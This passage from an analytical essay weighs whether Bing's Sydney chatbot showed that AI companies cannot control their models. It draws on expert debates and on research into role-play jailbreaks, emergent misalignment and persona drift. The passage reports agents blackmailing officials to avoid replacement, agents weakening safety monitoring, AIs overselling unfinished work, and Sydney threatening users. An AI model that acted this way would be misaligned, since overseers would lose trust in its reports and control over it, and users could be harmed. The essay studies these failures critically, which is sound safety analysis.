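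They also wanted different things done. In February, Mowshowitz asked people not to work on making AI more capable, and hoped that public anger would make companies more careful. He expected that any regulation would miss the real problem. In March, Yudkowsky went further in a TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, demanding that governments stop all large new training runs, everywhere and indefinitely. He had taken a little hope from hearing that people outside the industry, when they first learned of the danger, often said that maybe nobody should build AGI. Mowshowitz and Alexander both considered whether a small accident could prompt people to act in time. Yudkowsky wanted people to act on the argument because he feared that nobody would be left to learn from an accident.

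Alexander was closer to Mowshowitz, though they reacted differently to OpenAI's statement about AGI. Alexander compared it to an oil company's promises, while Mowshowitz called it a pleasant surprise in *AI #2*, even though he thought its safety plan would not work. Both suspected that Microsoft had left out useful training. That suspicion fits Mowshowitz's argument better than Yudkowsky's. Mowshowitz mainly complained that competition makes companies skip precautions they already have. Yudkowsky also thought the companies were careless, but he had spent years arguing that careful ones would fail too.

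## Does Sydney support the claim that companies cannot control their AIs?

Whether Sydney supports the claim that companies cannot control their AIs depends mostly on how Microsoft trained it, which the company never fully explained. People who followed the case closely also disagreed about whether a threatening message counts as misalignment.

### Threats and plans

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, wrote the post from which Mowshowitz took many of his examples. Its title called Bing "blatantly, aggressively misaligned", but Hubinger used a weak standard for misalignment, picking cases in which the chatbot did things that Microsoft and OpenAI presumably did not want. He was surprised at how badly the companies seemed to have fine-tuned it, since many of its failures were new or worse than ChatGPT's.

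John Wentworth, whose view Mowshowitz had relayed, objected that a language model's words may have nothing to do with what it is computing. A model can write that it is thinking about ways to kill somebody without any part of it working out how. Wentworth would have counted as evidence of misalignment a message that led a user to harm themselves, or one constructed to do so even if it failed. He thought that most of Hubinger's examples looked dramatically misaligned but did little harm.

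Wentworth fully accepted that Bing was misaligned if the word means doing what the designers tried to prevent, as Hubinger defined it. But he would then have expected a list of examples made up mainly of invented sources, which were probably much more common than threats and could get Microsoft sued. Hubinger replied that ChatGPT invented sources too, but that it was very hard to get ChatGPT to threaten anyone. This is a good answer, but it weakens the claim that companies cannot control their AIs, because it means that OpenAI already had a way to prevent most of the hostility.

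Commenters then argued about how strongly a threat indicates real intent. One pointed out that people who aren't planning to kill you almost never say that they are, so saying it must be some evidence of a plan. Wentworth answered that real murderers seldom announce their plans either, and that the words more likely come from an actor playing a villain. His argument is persuasive for a model that has learned from a lot of fiction. Another commenter would also have bet heavily against any real intention behind Bing's threats, but thought Wentworth was overconfident, because nobody had a principled way to tell empty words from words that reflect planning inside a model.

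Someone suggested a test in which a user tells Bing that reading a certain actor's name could drive them to suicide, and then provokes it. A commenter tried this in about five conversations and reported that Bing got annoyed, ended most of them, and never wrote the name. So few conversations can't settle much, but in these Bing's anger did not lead it to do what the user had said could harm them.

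Whether a model means what it writes or is playing a part matters less when other software acts on its output. In SayCan, a Google robotics project, a language model writes a plan and a separate system turns each step into movement. If the plan includes hurting someone, the robot may do it either way. Bing, by contrast, could only search and write. The commenter who raised this risk added that a second model could easily catch a harmful plan written in plain English, though checking every output would roughly double the cost.

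Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) have since measured what happens inside a model when it takes on a character. In *The Assistant Axis*, they had three openly available models play 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost. They collected 1,200 answers for each role and averaged the model's internal activity over only the answers in which it played the part. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the model's normal assistant character, so the researchers could use this resemblance as a scale and track where the model fell on it during a conversation.

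They then had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant when users wanted help with code or writing, but moved far from it when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature, as Roose had pressed Bing. A model's position depended much more on the user's latest message than on its position a turn earlier. If Bing worked similarly, the content of Roose's questions probably mattered more than the length of the chat, and it is less surprising that von Hagen needed only one message.

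Lu and colleagues also asked a model to play a role and then, in the next message, asked for something harmful, such as a strategy for a ransomware attack. The further the role took the model from its assistant persona, the more often it complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. A demon and an angel were about equally far from that persona, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Role-play can therefore change what a model will do, so it is less reassuring than it sounds to say that a model was only playing a part. The experiment doesn't show that a model playing a villain has goals that outlast the conversation, which misalignment in the strong sense would require.

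Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* whether Bing showed the first signs of the dangers he had written about, and answered "yes and no." He was mainly worried about AIs that develop goals of their own through long trial-and-error training. He thought Bing was more likely acting out a kind of story it had seen before. In his view, it posed no risk of global catastrophe, and more of the training that makes chatbots polite might easily fix its behavior.

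Karnofsky answered "yes" because companies were racing to build larger and larger "digital brains" without knowing what went on inside them. He found it disturbing that nobody could clearly explain why Bing behaved as it did. Some of this ignorance was due to secrecy, since Microsoft knew how it had trained Bing and outsiders didn't. But Microsoft could not have worked out, even from the full training history, why Bing quarrelled with the user who asked about Avatar but gave other people cinema times. Karnofsky also expected Bing to become less strange, and warned that this might falsely reassure people.

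### How Microsoft trained Sydney

Karnofsky based his guess about training on Gwern Branwen's hypothesis that Sydney was an early version of GPT-4 prepared in a hurry, which Mowshowitz had also found likely. Branwen thought that Microsoft had fine-tuned the model on sample dialogues, with little or no RLHF. He doubted that OpenAI would have shared its RLHF data, which had taken years and a lot of money to collect. RLHF is also difficult to get right, so a team with a hard deadline would have had good reason to avoid it. At the launch, Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's engineering work on responsible AI, described the preparations at length. She mentioned fine-tuning, thousands of simulated hostile conversations, and software to classify the results, but not RLHF.

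Bing's behaviour also fitted the hypothesis. A model that has only imitated good dialogues has seen few examples of how to recover when a dialogue goes wrong. Once it makes a mistake, the conversation no longer resembles its training data, and each strange reply makes another more likely. RLHF corrects mistakes the model itself has made. Branwen observed that ChatGPT tended to return to its usual manner after an odd exchange, while Bing got steadily worse. Bing also repeated itself the way base models do, a habit that human raters dislike and RLHF usually removes.

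Branwen later wrote that his hypothesis "has now been confirmed", but this is only partly true. After OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been using an early version of it. This did not show how Microsoft had trained that version. Branwen relied on The Wall Street Journal's report of OpenAI's warning as evidence that the model lacked RLHF, but the passages he quoted don't specify what kind of training it still needed. He also pointed to a tweet of 1 March by Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, who wrote that its new chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Branwen took this to mean that the earlier model had not gone through RLHF, though the tweet could equally mean that all the models had.

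There is also evidence against Branwen's hypothesis. In December 2023, Charles Duhigg reported in The New Yorker that Microsoft had used RLHF on its version of GPT-4, with hundreds of workers choosing between pairs of answers. Branwen said he did not know how to reconcile this with Sydney's behaviour. He suspected that Duhigg's sources at Microsoft had described training done after the scandal, but he allowed that Microsoft might have used RLHF earlier and done it very badly. His hypothesis still seems the most likely, but nobody at Microsoft or OpenAI has publicly confirmed the part that matters most here.

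Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of large language models, considered several other explanations for Sydney's behavior in an essay that Communications of the ACM republished. Four came from the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Microsoft might have released the model without safeguards, found its filter too annoying for a search engine, switched the filter off to learn from a limited release, or expected written instructions to be enough. In each case, Microsoft could have done more than it did.

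Marcus suggested that Microsoft had tried to use OpenAI's existing RLHF on the newer model and that it had not worked. Reinforcement learning can be very sensitive to small changes. For example, DeepMind's Atari-playing program broke down at Breakout if somebody moved the paddle up by a few pixels. If RLHF is similarly fragile, companies might have to redo it for every new model without knowing in advance whether it would work.

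A commenter on Hubinger's post offered a related explanation, that Microsoft had trained Bing to resist manipulation and it had learned to resist honest corrections as well. This would explain the Avatar dispute well, since the user was only correcting a date. If either explanation is right, Sydney is evidence that companies cannot control their AIs, because Microsoft trained the model to do one thing and got another. There is little direct evidence for either explanation. When somebody else stated the manipulation theory as fact, Branwen replied that outsiders did not know how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

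The test in India shows how Microsoft missed the problem. Parakhin wrote in February 2023 that Sydney had run in several markets for a year, mostly in India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". But a user had complained on Microsoft's own forum in November 2022. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quoted the chatbot telling the user, "I do not care or respect your feedback." Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, found that it had also called a user "irrelevant and doomed", and that a customer service representative on the forum had not understood the complaint. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team missed some cases.

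It is unclear which model wrote those replies. Microsoft told Matsakis that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models, and Parakhin described a gradual change from Microsoft's own model to OpenAI's. In *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that somebody at Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not told OpenAI's directors. If an early GPT-4 wrote the replies, Microsoft had a few months' notice of how this model behaved. If an older model wrote them, two models had produced similarly hostile replies, which would suggest that the cause was something Microsoft had added to both, perhaps its instructions or its dialogue data.

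A small amount of bad data can change a model's character considerably. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI got the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in a single field. A model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when they asked it for quick ways to make money.

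Wang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the model that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o behave badly, and weakening it made the bad models behave better. After further training on only 200 harmless examples, one model stopped behaving badly on any of their test questions. This supports Karnofsky's view that Bing might have been easy to fix. The findings also suggest how a hurried team could have spoiled a model without noticing, although nobody has shown that Microsoft's data had this effect.

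One commenter told Branwen that if Microsoft had skipped RLHF, Sydney was at least no evidence that OpenAI's methods fail. Branwen agreed about Sydney, but said that ChatGPT's jailbreaks had already shown the problems with RLHF. He compared the jailbreaks to the attacks described in "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", a 1996 article on how to take over a program by giving it more data than it had set aside memory for. Programmers spent decades fixing the flaws that allowed these attacks one at a time, because they did not want to give up the languages that made them common. Branwen feared that AI developers would treat jailbreaks the same way.

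He did think Sydney showed that a large company would ignore a warning from the people who had built the model, even when a partial remedy existed. This is Mowshowitz's complaint about competition. It has better support than the claim that companies cannot control their AIs, and the only evidence it needs is The Wall Street Journal's report and the launch date.

### Models with more safety training

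Neglect is a much weaker explanation for the behavior of later models, which companies have trained far more carefully. MIRI's paper on developers' limited control relies mostly on these models and does not use Sydney as an example. In July 2025, for instance, xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Grok then began calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting antisemitic remarks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, complained that changing the instructions had not helped and that the problem was deeper in the model. The company eventually had to instruct Grok not to look up its earlier statements on controversial subjects, to guard against the kind of loop Mowshowitz had suspected in Bing.

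MIRI also cites experiments by Lynch and colleagues in which AI agents faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. Models from every developer in the study sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach a goal. This is much closer to what Wentworth asked for than anything Sydney did, because the models reasoned their way to a harmful act and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers had left the models few other options, so the results show what the models can do under pressure but don't measure how often they would do it in normal work.

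More mundane behavior is better evidence than Sydney that companies cannot control their AIs in normal work. MIRI quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who describes current AIs as overselling their work, playing down problems, and claiming to have finished when they haven't. During 2026 OpenAI published a series of cases in which its own agents had misbehaved, including two in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent all of this. Sydney's behavior would have been similar evidence if it had occurred despite proper training by Microsoft.

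In October 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. If so, the risk could rise as the models become more capable, even if Anthropic's training gets no worse.

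Models seem to behave better in ordinary chat. When Lu and colleagues put harmful questions directly to their three models, they got harmful answers between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent of the time. When they first told the models to play a character who would be likely to comply, the rate rose to between 65 and 89 per cent. These were not the leading companies' best models, and the researchers took the prompts from a collection of jailbreaks. Still, the result is much like Alexander's description of ChatGPT, which usually behaved but which a determined user could persuade to misbehave. The researchers concluded that training only "loosely tethers" a model to its assistant character.

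They also cut harmful answers to these jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent in two of the models by keeping the models' internal activity from moving too far from the assistant end of the scale. This caused no overall loss on tests of general ability. That is a useful degree of control, though many attacks still succeed.

MIRI goes further and describes the friendly assistant as a persona that AIs "are trained to fake". Lu and colleagues' results don't really support this. When they pushed base models towards the assistant end of the scale, the models wrote more like therapists and consultants, so the assistant seems to build on helpful human characters the model had already learned. The problem is that the assistant is one character among many, and a model can stop playing it.

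MIRI cites an estimate of about 76,000 conversations a day with a severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality, but doesn't give the total number of conversations. The estimate is alarming because so many people might come to harm, but without the total we can't tell how common such failures are, or conclude that developers have little control over what their models usually do. Altogether, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the claim that companies lack reliable control, particularly over agents and against determined users. It doesn't support the broader impression, which MIRI's title can give, that the companies' training achieves very little.

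### Was Sydney a warning shot?

Mowshowitz had hoped that Sydney would alarm people while AI was still nearly harmless. By 2024 Branwen had concluded that such hopes were mistaken, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Branwen argued that nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, by definition, so anybody who was not worried before can call it a minor bug and move on. On this view, people who say they will take a risk seriously after a warning shot haven't said what would convince them.

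Branwen argued that an early attempt at manipulation by an AI will probably look clumsy, and that people will laugh at it as they laugh at a small child who threatens to kill them. His main example was Sydney. Users set its outbursts to music and demanded its return. Each time nothing bad follows, people get more used to the behaviour, and Branwen noted that many industrial accidents follow a long series of ignored near misses.

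Another commenter objected that some limited disasters do change policy. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident led to much stricter American regulation, and seven deaths from poisoned Tylenol led to tamper-evident packaging. Branwen replied that worse events had changed little. He counted at least eight nuclear accidents more serious than Three Mile Island, which had killed nobody, and cited a cult that poisoned more than 700 Americans without much consequence. The commenter largely conceded.

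Branwen was right that the amount of harm is a poor guide to how people will respond. But he began by saying that there would be no warning shots, and people did act in his opponent's examples. The more modest conclusion is that nobody can rely on a warning shot. This strengthens Alexander's existing doubt about the fire alarm argument.

Sydney led Microsoft to change its product. The company limited the length of chats and, by 1 March, had given most users a choice of modes, including a creative one and a more factual one. There is less evidence that Microsoft changed how it decided what to release. Parakhin complained that his team would never get improvements out if closing loopholes kept distracting it. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, still told The New Yorker in late 2023, "You have to experiment in public."

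Sydney's effect on policy is even harder to find. Marcus called on Congress to investigate what had gone wrong and to restrict such releases, arguing that nobody tests new medicines on the public this way. Congress does not appear to have investigated. Public concern about AI grew that spring, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also in the news, and nobody has separated Sydney's effect from theirs.

Sydney's most lasting effect may be on other models. Branwen predicted in 2023 that later models would learn the Sydney character from articles and screenshots online, and in 2024 he cited reports of similar characters in several of them, most strikingly a base model from Meta. In *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz still considered the effect permanent. Branwen's *'Bing Sydney AI' directory* lists a 2024 article in which Roose describes trying to improve his "tainted reputation" with chatbots. A base model can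 imitate almost anyone, so its ability to imitate Sydney is unsurprising. Developers who don't want the character to appear in a finished assistant now have to train against it or keep it out of their data.
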